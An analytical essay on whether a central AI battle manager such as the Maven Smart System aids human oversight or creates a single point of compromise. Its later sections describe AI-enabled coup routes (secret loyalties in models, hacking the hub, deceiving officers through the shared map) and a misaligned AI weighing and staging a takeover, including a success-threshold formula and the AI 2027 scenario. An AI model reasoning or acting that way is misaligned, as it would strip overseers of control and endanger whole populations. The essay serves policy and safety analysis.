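# Central AI battle managers: one place for human oversight or one point of compromise

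## What an AI battle manager does and what it means to centralize one

A battle manager is the person, team or software that decides which sensor watches what and which weapon engages which target. For most of the twentieth century, officers did this in a room with maps, telephones and radar plots. Armed forces are now moving much of the work into shared software, in which AI models pick out possible targets from sensor data and match them with weapons. This software becomes more useful with each sensor and weapon it connects to, so armed forces have a steady incentive to use one system for a whole force. A battle manager is a hub if most of a force's sensing, planning and weapon assignment passes through it.

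People disagree about whether a central AI battle manager makes military AI safer. Some expect one system to be easier to watch, audit and stop than many machines acting separately. Others expect it to give command of the whole force to whoever controls that system, whether an intruder, a leader, a supplier or the AI itself. Both arguments depend heavily on what "centralized" means, and the word has several meanings.

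### From detection to strike

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. American doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where the target is), track, target (choose a weapon), engage and assess.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the main American battle-management software takes a target from detection to strike. In an example invented for this report, a drone films a mobile missile launcher driving out of a shed, and a computer-vision model (software trained to recognize objects in images) draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label and can call up radar, intercepted signals and satellite pictures on the same map, which also shows friendly forces and civilians in the area. Once the analyst accepts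 the launcher as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, using factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect through the same sensor feeds.

The job is hard because assigning a weapon to one target can leave another uncovered. Suppose battery A can reach two launchers and battery B can reach only one of them. If A fires at the launcher that B could have hit, the other one escapes. Someone who sees both batteries and both launchers can easily avoid this mistake. But with hundreds of targets, and drones that must leave one road to watch another, there are more possible pairings than a staff can compare by hand. This is the practical case for pooling the information, apart from safety.

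Before Maven, staff pooled detections by hand, moving them among eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit because an exercise is less demanding than a war, but even a cell several times larger than the one in the exercises would be far smaller than the one in Iraq.

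### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The project produced software called the Maven Smart System. An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called it "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and the positions of friendly troops. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Large language models let users ask questions about this data in ordinary English. Anthropic's Claude has supplied that part, though the company and the Pentagon fell out over terms of use in 2026.

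Use of Maven has spread quickly, helped by the war with Iran that began in February 2026, in which American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. How the number grew between those dates is less certain. In May, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, still told Congress "over 50 thousand", while CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extending Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that in October the Marine Corps opened Maven to every command, including reserves, on any applicable network, after previously limiting it to certain commands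 on a single secret network.

These counts measure how widely Maven is used, not how many people can order a strike. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that Marines now file their routine situation reports through Maven and that the Pentagon is adding logistics, force readiness and budget data to it. Many of the hundred thousand users presumably never work on targeting.

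On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. Programs of record have their own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, and they are about as permanent as Pentagon programs get. In the same memo, Feinberg moved Maven's administration and oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Newsroom America noted.

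In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, a former senior defense official asked whether Maven is a command system or a shared picture, and called the two "fundamentally different things". (CJADC2, for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) A shared picture shows where everything is and sends possible targets to people elsewhere for review, while a command system also carries the orders. The official also worried that Palantir might make Maven the "platform of platforms" and lock the military in for a decade.

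Stanley's testimony and the Pentagon's public demonstrations suggest that Maven is a tool for command. Stanley told Congress that the office and European Command have jointly built Maven into a command-and-control capability there, to replace the old common picture. In the demonstrations, a user orders a strike without leaving the program. But people who spoke to DefenseScoop for *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* in August said the department had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. Maven can already do a command system's work, but it is better described as a hub under construction, because the public evidence does not show that most of the force takes its orders through it.

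Officials say that people, not software, approve strikes. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March 2026 video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. By official accounts, Maven is the supporting kind. But before anyone approves a strike, Maven's models determine which boxes appear on the screen, and its algorithm determines which weapon heads the list.

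### Ways to run a force without a hub

The best-known list of alternatives comes from work on drone swarms, large groups of machines that coordinate with one another. Paul Scharre wrote a report on swarms, published by the think tank CNAS (2014). His *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) ordered the methods of controlling a swarm from most to least centralized. The launcher from the earlier example shows how these methods differ.

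- Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which compares them all and sends one to the launcher. This can produce a good plan fast, but it needs a lot of bandwidth, and a detailed plan can break when the situation changes.
- Under hierarchical control, drones answer to a squad-level controller, which answers to a higher one. The nearest squad deals with the launcher and reports upward.
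- In coordination by consensus, the drones vote or hold an auction. Each one announces how soon it could reach the launcher, and the best bid wins. Short messages are enough, so this works on poor connections.
- In emergent coordination, nobody sends messages at all. Each drone reacts to what it sees the others do, like a bird in a flock. An enemy cannot jam messages that do not exist, but the group may need several tries to settle on a good answer, and its commanders cannot always predict what it will do.

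Scharre expected mixtures to work best, for instance with flock-like behavior for close tactics, central software moving squads, and people setting the strategy. This matters for comparisons with Maven because a real force contains ships, missile batteries and officers with their own authority, and already works as a hierarchy. The realistic alternative to a hub is therefore some mixture, and a pure swarm is the extreme case.

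Even the most decentralized systems can be partly centralized. A drone swarm with no leader in the air may still run identical software from one company and pursue a goal that one commander entered before launch.

### Three senses of "centralized"

The oldest of these senses concerns where the machines are and how they connect. The engineer Paul Baran wanted a network that would keep several hundred military stations connected after a nuclear attack, and in *On Distributed Communications* (1964) he compared three layouts. In a centralized network, every station connects to one node, and destroying that node cuts off all of them. A "decentralized" network joins several such stars together, so destroying a few nodes can still break it up. A distributed network is a mesh with many routes between any two stations. Baran simulated attacks on a mesh of 324 stations and found that, with about three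 times the minimum number of links, nearly every station that survived very heavy damage could still reach the other survivors.

Baran measured survivability as the share of stations that survive and stay connected to the largest surviving group. By that measure, a station the enemy had secretly taken over would count as a survivor.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added the other two senses in 2017, in a scheme that Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2022) summarize in *When is a DAO Decentralized?*. The architectural dimension is how many computers make up a system, which is close to Baran's concern. The logical dimension is how the interface and data fit together, or roughly whether the computers behave as one system. The political dimension is how many people or organizations control the computers.

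A system can be centralized in one respect and decentralized in another. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) give the example of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model on their own data and one server combines the results. Engineers often call this decentralized because the data stay on the devices, although every device depends on the server. They conclude that the word means little unless the speaker specifies what is decentralized, such as ownership or authority.

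Maven shows the same split. Architecturally it is spreading out, with nodes going to forward units. Logically it is close to a single system. Palantir describes users as sharing one live, synchronized view, and Stanley calls it a "single-pane-of-glass" that runs from the forward operator to the President. Politically it is mixed, because regional commanders run their own operations through it while one program office manages the software and one company integrates it. Who could seize a hub depends on how many people can change the software, grant accounts or send orders to everything at once.

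Spreading out the machines, which is Baran's remedy, should protect against bombs. That threat is real, since Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Stanley's testimony sets out a plan for three tiers of military computing, from national centers of more than 100 megawatts down to movable "data centers in a box" of up to one megawatt, which could work even without a connection.

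Adding data centers does much less to protect against stolen passwords or tampered software. Suppose Maven ran in fifty data centers instead of five, all accepting the same accounts. Someone who stole an administrator's password could use it at every site. If someone tampered with a computer-vision model so that it labeled ambulances as launchers, the next routine update would carry the flaw to all fifty sites. Limits on each account do help. A Marine's login, for instance, works only in the domains that Marine has permission to enter, so a thief gains far less from it than from an administrator's. But such limits divide authority, which is decentralization in the political sense, and they don't depend on the number of data centers.

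### Failure and compromise

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system from working, while a single point of compromise is a part that lets whoever captures it control the whole system. Scharre was referring to both when he wrote that a swarm with no central controller cannot be "crippled or hijacked in toto".

Many parts of a system are single points of failure without being single points of compromise. Losing one stops the system, but capturing it doesn't give an attacker control. Suppose a command center runs on one power plant and has no backup. An enemy who bombs or captures the plant can shut down the center but cannot use the plant to direct aircraft. An administrator's account can be the reverse. If forty-nine colleagues hold the same powers, deleting one account stops nothing, but an attacker who steals it may be able to redirect the entire system.

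Backups protect against the loss of a command post but can increase the risk that the enemy gains control of one. Suppose three command posts can each issue orders, and in a given war each has a 10 percent chance of being knocked out and a 10 percent chance of falling under enemy control, independently of the others. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is general.

| Rule for issuing an order | Chance that no order can go out | Chance that the enemy can issue orders |
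|---|---|---|
| Any one post is enough | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The small figures all depend on the posts being independent. If all three run the same software, they could all be lost to a single flaw, and the chance of losing all three would be much closer to the chance of losing one.

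## The case for one hub: a single place to watch, record and stop

The case for human oversight at a hub starts with a shortage of people. A force with a thousand drones, ships and missile batteries cannot put a careful human judge beside each one, so it has to decide where to put the few it has. The obvious place is the hub, where the information already comes together.

The full argument has four premises. It is a composite, because none of the people named here argues all of it.

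- People can attend to few things at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call humans "serial processors" who can solve only one complex problem at a time. People can switch quickly between problems, but the others still have to wait.
- A hub can reveal conflicts between platforms that no single platform can detect. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes an inquiry into an American missile battery that shot down a British jet. The inquiry found that the battery's crew lacked "the widest possible 'picture' of the airspace around them".
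- One log and one version of the software are easier to test and audit than hundreds. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want a continuous archive of what the AI did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators entered. Without auditability, they write, technical performance "reduces command authority to observation".
- One command can halt everything. Annett and Giordano want cutoffs that work immediately. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, propose that if the same anomaly appears across many of a force's AI models, the AI should receive an order to disengage. Somebody has to be watching many models together to notice such a pattern.

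If all four hold, a force should connect its platforms to one hub and put its supervisors, inspectors and off switch there. But some of these writers want things that fit badly with that conclusion. Annett and Giordano want human command at every level, including field supervisors who can override the AI on the spot. Feldman and colleagues want operators to compare and switch between several different models running side by side, which is close to the opposite of using one software version.

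### How many platforms one person can supervise

Robotics has a simple formula for how many robots one person can manage at once, a number Olsen and Goodrich call "fan-out" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard.

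platforms per supervisor = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone can fly for 9 minutes before it needs a person's attention for 1 minute. Each drone takes 1 minute of that person's time in every 10, so one person can handle 10 drones. A force of 1,000 drones needs 100 supervisors on duty at any moment.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no spare time and assumes that the drones never need help at the same time. If each of the ten needs help a tenth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time. Requests overlap more in battle, since one enemy attack can trigger dozens of them together.

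Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding each drone's waiting time to its interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 2 minutes for attention, one person can handle only 4 of them. In a simulation of drones attacking air defenses, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Drones waited mostly because operators had lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed attention. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people did markedly worse when busy more than 70 percent of the time. That limit alone would reduce the capacity in the example from 10 drones to 7.

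One person can oversee more robots when the robots are more capable. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how much help a single robot needed while learning four tasks. The least demanding task took 21 seconds of a person's time in a run of 2,472 seconds, and the most demanding took 42 seconds in 1,365. On those averages, ten robots would fill between 9 and 31 percent of one operator's time. The paper warns that the averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at once.

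There is no universal limit on how many drones one person can supervise, according to Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, because it varies with the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves. In their experiments, 34 people watched short clips of simulated swarms and reported the color of a drone that had vanished. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, while steps of two made little difference. The task was much simpler than supervising weapons, but the result suggests that a hub shouldn't suddenly hand one supervisor another's whole fleet.

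### What changes when the hub refers only exceptions

A hub can reduce the number of supervisors needed by answering most requests itself. Suppose it settles nine in ten instantly and refers the tenth to a person. An average drone would then run for 90 minutes between referrals, so one person could cover 91 drones, and 11 supervisors would be enough for the whole force. But the referred cases will probably be the difficult ones, and if each takes 5 minutes instead of 1, the force needs 53 supervisors.

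| Assumption (a drone needs attention after 9 minutes) | Drones per supervisor | Supervisors for 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Each request takes 1 minute | 10 | 100 |
| The same, with supervisors busy at most 70% of the time | 7 | 143 |
| The same as the first row, but each request waits 2 minutes | 4 | 250 |
| Hub settles 9 requests in 10; the rest take 1 minute each | 91 | 11 |
| Hub settles 9 requests in 10; the rest take 5 minutes each | 19 | 53 |

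The last two rows leave out waiting, which Cummings and Mitchell's results suggest would still matter. They also modeled a highly automated system in which the operator steps in only for exceptions, which should remove most of the queue. Capacity was still 36 percent lower than the formula predicted, because operators were slow to notice when they were needed.

The larger assumption is that the hub picks the right exceptions, which requires it to recognize when it may be wrong. If its vision model labels an ambulance as a missile launcher with 99 percent certainty, nothing triggers a referral, and the supervisors spend their time on blurry images instead. A thousand drones that each make a request every 9 minutes produce about 6,700 requests an hour. If one in a hundred involves a serious error and the hub fails to refer a tenth of those, the supervisors never see about seven serious errors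 an hour. They could check a random sample of the cases that the hub settled alone, but the sample would have to be large to catch errors this rare, and the extra staff would reduce the savings.

Referring exceptions does not require a hub, either, since each drone could send its own hard cases to a person. A hub pools those cases, so that any free supervisor can take the next one and nobody sits idle while a colleague falls behind. It also combines forty drones' requests about the same truck into one question. Pooling is a real advantage, but most of the drop from 100 supervisors to 11 comes from letting software decide.

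### One person and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on how many machines one person can direct comes from OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested robot swarms in mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

The study covered one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground robots on a three-dimensional map. On the main days the team had 81 to 93 physical vehicles ready, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as an order to survey a building. A central software dispatcher then chose suitable vehicles nearby and, for some kinds of order, kept their assignments from clashing.

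The researchers measured workload by recording the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. About 3 percent of usable scores over 12 shifts (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

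The overload came in bursts. On the day senior visitors watched, the team tried to launch everything at once, and 16 percent of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest episode came on another day, while the commander struggled with a failing network and almost nothing was flying. One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles and someone had to pick them by hand. This supports part of the case for a hub, because central software that assigned the vehicles let one person direct so many.

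It is much less clear how well that person could oversee the swarm. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model built for a person supervising one aircraft. Stress also appears to have raised some scores, so the 3 percent figure could be too high or too low. It measures the commander's workload, not whether the commander would have caught a mistake. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, and the system used a lookup table to identify each tag. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors might misidentify more things and add to the workload.

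The commander also had a lot of help from teammates. One often told the commander which orders to issue, and others watched for safety and changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another swarm effort in the program, lists five human roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who monitored the network and individual machines. In a statement about delivery drones, quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step and not "a final solution".

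One command may not always stop everything immediately. On one windy afternoon, drones of one type began falling out of the sky, and teammates urged the commander to recall them all. The commander could not issue the order until the system was receiving the vehicles' positions again. It is harder to know whether an order to halt would be reliable in a war, with an enemy jamming the network.

### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

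On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defense and fired.

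The battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery that had proper voice and data links. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board of inquiry thought a better view of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew identify the jet as friendly. The battery had also never loaded the codes for one of the two relevant IFF modes, and the board believed the missing links might have made those codes harder to obtain.

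So the accident supports connecting weapons to a wider picture. But the board listed eight contributory factors, and the defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The jet's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and a working reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

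Better links alone would not have fixed most of these problems. A hub using the same criteria could have shown the Tornado as a missile on every screen in the force, unless it also compared the track with known flights. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on April 2, which suggests that missing equipment at one battery was not the whole problem.

The command structure was also already partly centralized. An air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defense. Yet the published procedures for flying home did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions or the range of their missiles, and in 2003 the people responsible for coordinating the two missed the conflict. A hub is supposed to catch such conflicts, and software that showed the routes and the batteries on one map might have flagged this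 one.

The battery lacked information that a data link showing friendly flights could have supplied, whether the authority to fire lay with the crew, the battalion or a central hub. The inquiry is therefore good evidence for sharing information about friendly flights and much weaker evidence for centralizing the decision to fire. It is also a reminder that a force built around a hub will sometimes have units whose equipment has not arrived.

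### Testing, records and accountability

The Pentagon has made a similar audit argument. In the March 2026 memo ordering Maven to become a program of record, Feinberg argued that formal status would allow rigorous testing and evaluation standards and make clear who is accountable for the software's performance, as Manson (2026) reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*.

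The expectation is reasonable, because a program with a budget and a responsible office gives inspectors someone to question and a standard to check against. But the memo was a forecast from an official who also wanted to roll Maven out quickly, not evidence that the testing has happened. The benefit it describes also comes from formal status rather than centralization, since the Pentagon could impose the same standards on twenty separate systems. A single system does give inspectors less to learn, and a fix can reach everyone at once.

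Testers would have an easier job with Maven than with hundreds of unrelated programs, but they would have to certify it more than once. Even a single version behaves differently depending on the sensors, data and weapons connected to it, so a test with one set of sources is only a limited guide to how it will behave with another.

A single log helps investigators only if it records what they need. On the last day at Fort Campbell, the two commanders ran the swarm together, which the designers had not planned for. The log did not show which of them had issued an order, and it omitted some orders from the mission plan, so Adams and colleagues, who had built the system, could not reconstruct who had ordered what. A military hub with many users would need to record from the start who issued each order.

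Feinberg's promise of "accountability for performance" is also limited. The program's managers may have to answer for the error rate if Maven mislabels too many vehicles, but the promise does not cover who is responsible for the deaths if an officer approves a strike on one of those vehicles. Even the management is divided, with the Army handling Maven's contracts, Stanley's office overseeing the program, and regional commands using it in operations.

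## The case against one hub: whoever takes it takes the force

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), three groups might try to take over the AI that controls a military: foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the system, and leaders in office who want more power than the law allows.

Most writers who worry about this write about military AI in general, not battle managers. Their argument extends to a hub in four steps.

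1. The force obeys the hub. Platforms act on orders that reach them through it, without checking them anywhere else.
2. Few people or processes control the hub. A process might be the channel that sends out software updates, or the program that grants accounts.
3. Nobody further down can refuse an order.
4. The result may be irreversible, because the people who would want to undo it no longer have a force to do it with.

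### Who obeys the hub, and who controls it

American forces today do not obey Maven in this sense, so an intruder who took it over could mislead them but not command them. The intruder could hide launchers, label a hospital as a barracks and move a bad strike to the top of the list, and hurried staff might approve it. But if a destroyer received an order to shell its home port, the crew would refuse, or at least call to check.

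A drone has no crew to question an order, so it acts on any message with the right credentials unless its designers gave it another way to check. Armed forces are moving from crewed to uncrewed weapons one weapon at a time, so a hub may shift from advising people to commanding machines without a clear date for the change.

Many people also still share control of Maven, so if an administrator misused it, colleagues could notice and reverse the changes. Automation shrinks this group, because software that maintains itself needs fewer maintainers. The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), Amodei reduces that handful to one person. Critics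 such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating such risks to win regulation that would hurt open AI models.

A hub can still be designed to send an order only after several commanders agree, no matter how few people it takes to run the machines.

### Why a coup needs soldiers

Traditional weapons are limited partly because their human operators "may refuse unethical orders", according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought this limit applied to every government. In *On Violence*, quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this.

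A coup does not need many active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites one by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and another by 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. The check on plotters is that they need everyone else to stand aside.

Tom Davidson explains how coup plotters get soldiers to cooperate in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview that draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each wants to be on the winning side and does what the others seem likely to do. Under a stable government, even soldiers who hate it obey, because they expect their colleagues to arrest rebels. Plotters have to reverse that expectation quickly. They may seize a radio station and announce that they have won. Or they may call the senior officers to a meeting and tell them that everyone present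 has already agreed, a claim that starts to become true if nobody objects.

In a mature democracy this trick rarely works, because soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. South Korea came close to testing it in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Hundreds of troops went to the National Assembly, and Yoon ordered officers to remove lawmakers by force before they could vote to lift it, according to The Korea Times (2025). Some lawmakers climbed over walls to get in, and they held the vote within two and a half hours. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, reports that soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly and some resisted.

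Citizens and lawmakers had also barricaded the entrances, so reluctant soldiers were not the only obstacle. Such reluctance is not dependable, either. I-CONnect also notes that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote. Robots given Yoon's order would have cleared the chamber as fast as they could, without hesitating, unless their designers had made them refuse.

Plotters need a small force that acts and a large one that does nothing, and a hub could help them with both. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough if 10 percent of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A plotter who controlled the hub could keep the 90 percent inactive by using its power to halt everything with one command, which supporters of a hub count as a safety feature.

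Designers could build machines that refuse illegal orders, but today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of law to its human operators. Davidson and colleagues would prefer autonomous systems that sometimes refuse an order even when a military leader insists it is legal. They expect resistance, because people may not trust an AI to make such judgments. An AI also tends to know less than a person about what is happening in the world, so false news can fool it more easily. A leader with a better AI could use it to search for a legal argument that the military's AI would accept.

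The same difficulty arises with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says human control helped the world avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could allow for the kind of disobedience this involved. A drone that can refuse an illegal order can also wrongly refuse a legal one in the middle of a battle, so armed forces will be tempted to leave out the ability to refuse.

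### Whether people could take the force back

South Korea recovered. Just Security recounts that the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025 and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026. Even successful plotters have sometimes had to give up power. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with them, and a country works badly when its people won't cooperate.

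Davidson and colleagues expect very advanced AI to weaken this check as well. New rulers could replace striking workers with machines, then replace their own supporters, and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. They add that other countries might still prevent this if the rulers controlled only one.

The claim that the result could be irreversible is the weakest of the four steps when applied to a hub, because it depends on how much of the economy runs without people. Drones still need people to charge, arm and repair them. Someone who captured the hub of a half-automated force might have only days before needing help from people who could refuse. That could still be enough for a coup, which depends on speed, but keeping power afterward would require far more than the hub.

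### Four routes through military AI

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Their arguments are about systems much more capable than those of April 2025, and the scenarios they use as illustrations are invented.

The first route is a flawed command structure, in which the weapons have a singular loyalty, meaning their designers openly built them to obey one person or a small group. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they follow the head of state's orders. The developers train the robots to follow both those orders and the law but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order.

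A secret loyalty is hidden obedience to someone other than the official commanders. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI. In their scenario, the executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and a military eventually buys one of the systems. Such a system could adapt its actions to serve the executive, which makes it more dangerous than a backdoor that triggers a few preset actions. In 2025, they thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. They expected this to get easier as AI took over AI research and fewer people watched the work.

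The third route is hacking. In their scenario, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking AI breaks into many of the military's systems at once, disables some, and uses the others to impose martial law.

The last route is to build a new force in secret. A company that has automated its factories could make an army of small drones before anyone had time to stop it. This is the only one of the four routes that does not require the military to have already deployed AI widely.

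| Route | Does it need a hub? | What a hub changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | No. A thousand separate robots could all put one person first. | One rule about whose orders count covers the whole force. |
| Secret loyalties | No, if many platforms use AI from the same developer. | One compromised model is enough. |
| Hacking | No, but without a hub the attacker must break into many systems. | One break-in may be enough. |
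| Secret build-up | No. The new force stands outside the military. | Little, unless the plotters also disable the hub. |

A hub adds most to the risk of hacking. It also adds to the risk of a flawed command structure, because persuading one program office to adopt a bad rule is easier than persuading twenty. Removing the hub would do much less to prevent secret loyalties if one company still supplied everyone. It might even backfire against a secretly built drone army, since the defenders would want the best coordination they could get. Davidson and colleagues' remedies include buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it for a coup, which is closer to dividing a hub's powers than to abolishing it.

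### A coup by advice

A hub could help plotters even if every weapon still had a human crew. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a military is used to asking AI for strategic advice. Several companies offer such systems, but most personnel use the best one. A group of high-ranking officers comes to believe that the civilian government will betray the country. Some of them are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, and they use these to take over the system. It then tells everyone in the military simultaneously that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers occupy the main government buildings and meet no serious opposition from the rest of the military.

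This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio station, and it could be more persuasive. An AI adviser could give each officer the reasons most likely to persuade that officer, whereas a broadcast is the same for everyone. A battle manager could go further, because it also produces the map that officers see. A colonel deciding whether to resist might be shown neighboring brigades moving to join the plotters when those brigades had never left their barracks.

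The weakness is that officers have telephones and television, and some would call a friend in the next brigade and learn the truth. But asking around is risky in a coup, because a question can reveal which side the caller is on, and the lie may need to last only a few hours. Of these scenarios, this one is closest to what armed forces have already deployed, because it requires a trusted shared screen but no robot soldiers. Maven already provides the shared screen, though the public evidence does not show that officers would believe it over their own colleagues in a political crisis.

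### If the taker is the AI itself

A misaligned AI, one pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, could exploit a hub in much the same way as a human plotter. Davidson and colleagues note that this kind of scheming closely resembles a secret loyalty. In both cases, an AI hides its real aims until it can act on them. But a person installs a secret loyalty deliberately, while misaligned aims emerge from training by accident. Plotters might also seize power with misaligned AI systems that later turn on them.

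Whether a misaligned AI would try is a separate question from whether it could. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the choice to that of an employee who considers hacking the company's payment system. What matters is how good the prize is, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad it would be to fail, how the employee feels about the steps along the way, and how good life is without stealing. Leaving aside feelings about the steps, this reduces to a simple rule. The AI gains by trying if

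chance of success > (value of behaving − value of failing) / (value of succeeding − value of failing)

Suppose an AI values seizing a force at 100, continuing to behave at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. It would therefore behave if the force were made up of separate systems and its chance were 5 percent, but try if it already ran a hub and its chance were 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same AI, with the same aims, could be safe in one position and dangerous in another.

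Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" from "non-easy" power-seeking. An attempt is easy if it is very likely to succeed, so the AI can more or less ignore what would happen if it failed. A hub can turn a non-easy attempt into an easy one. It can also remove the need for allies. If separate AI systems run separate parts of a force, a takeover may require several of them to be misaligned, to find a way to cooperate and to agree on how to divide what they gain. This protection is weaker if every part runs the same model, because copies may well share the same flaws.

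*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story of an AI takeover, has two endings. In the bad one, the decisive step is persuasion rather than a break-in. A misaligned system called Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027, but this would be risky because people could still "pull the plug". Instead, it makes itself useful and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. The generals overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. A Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. By 2030, a successor to both systems controls a vast robot economy and kills nearly everyone.

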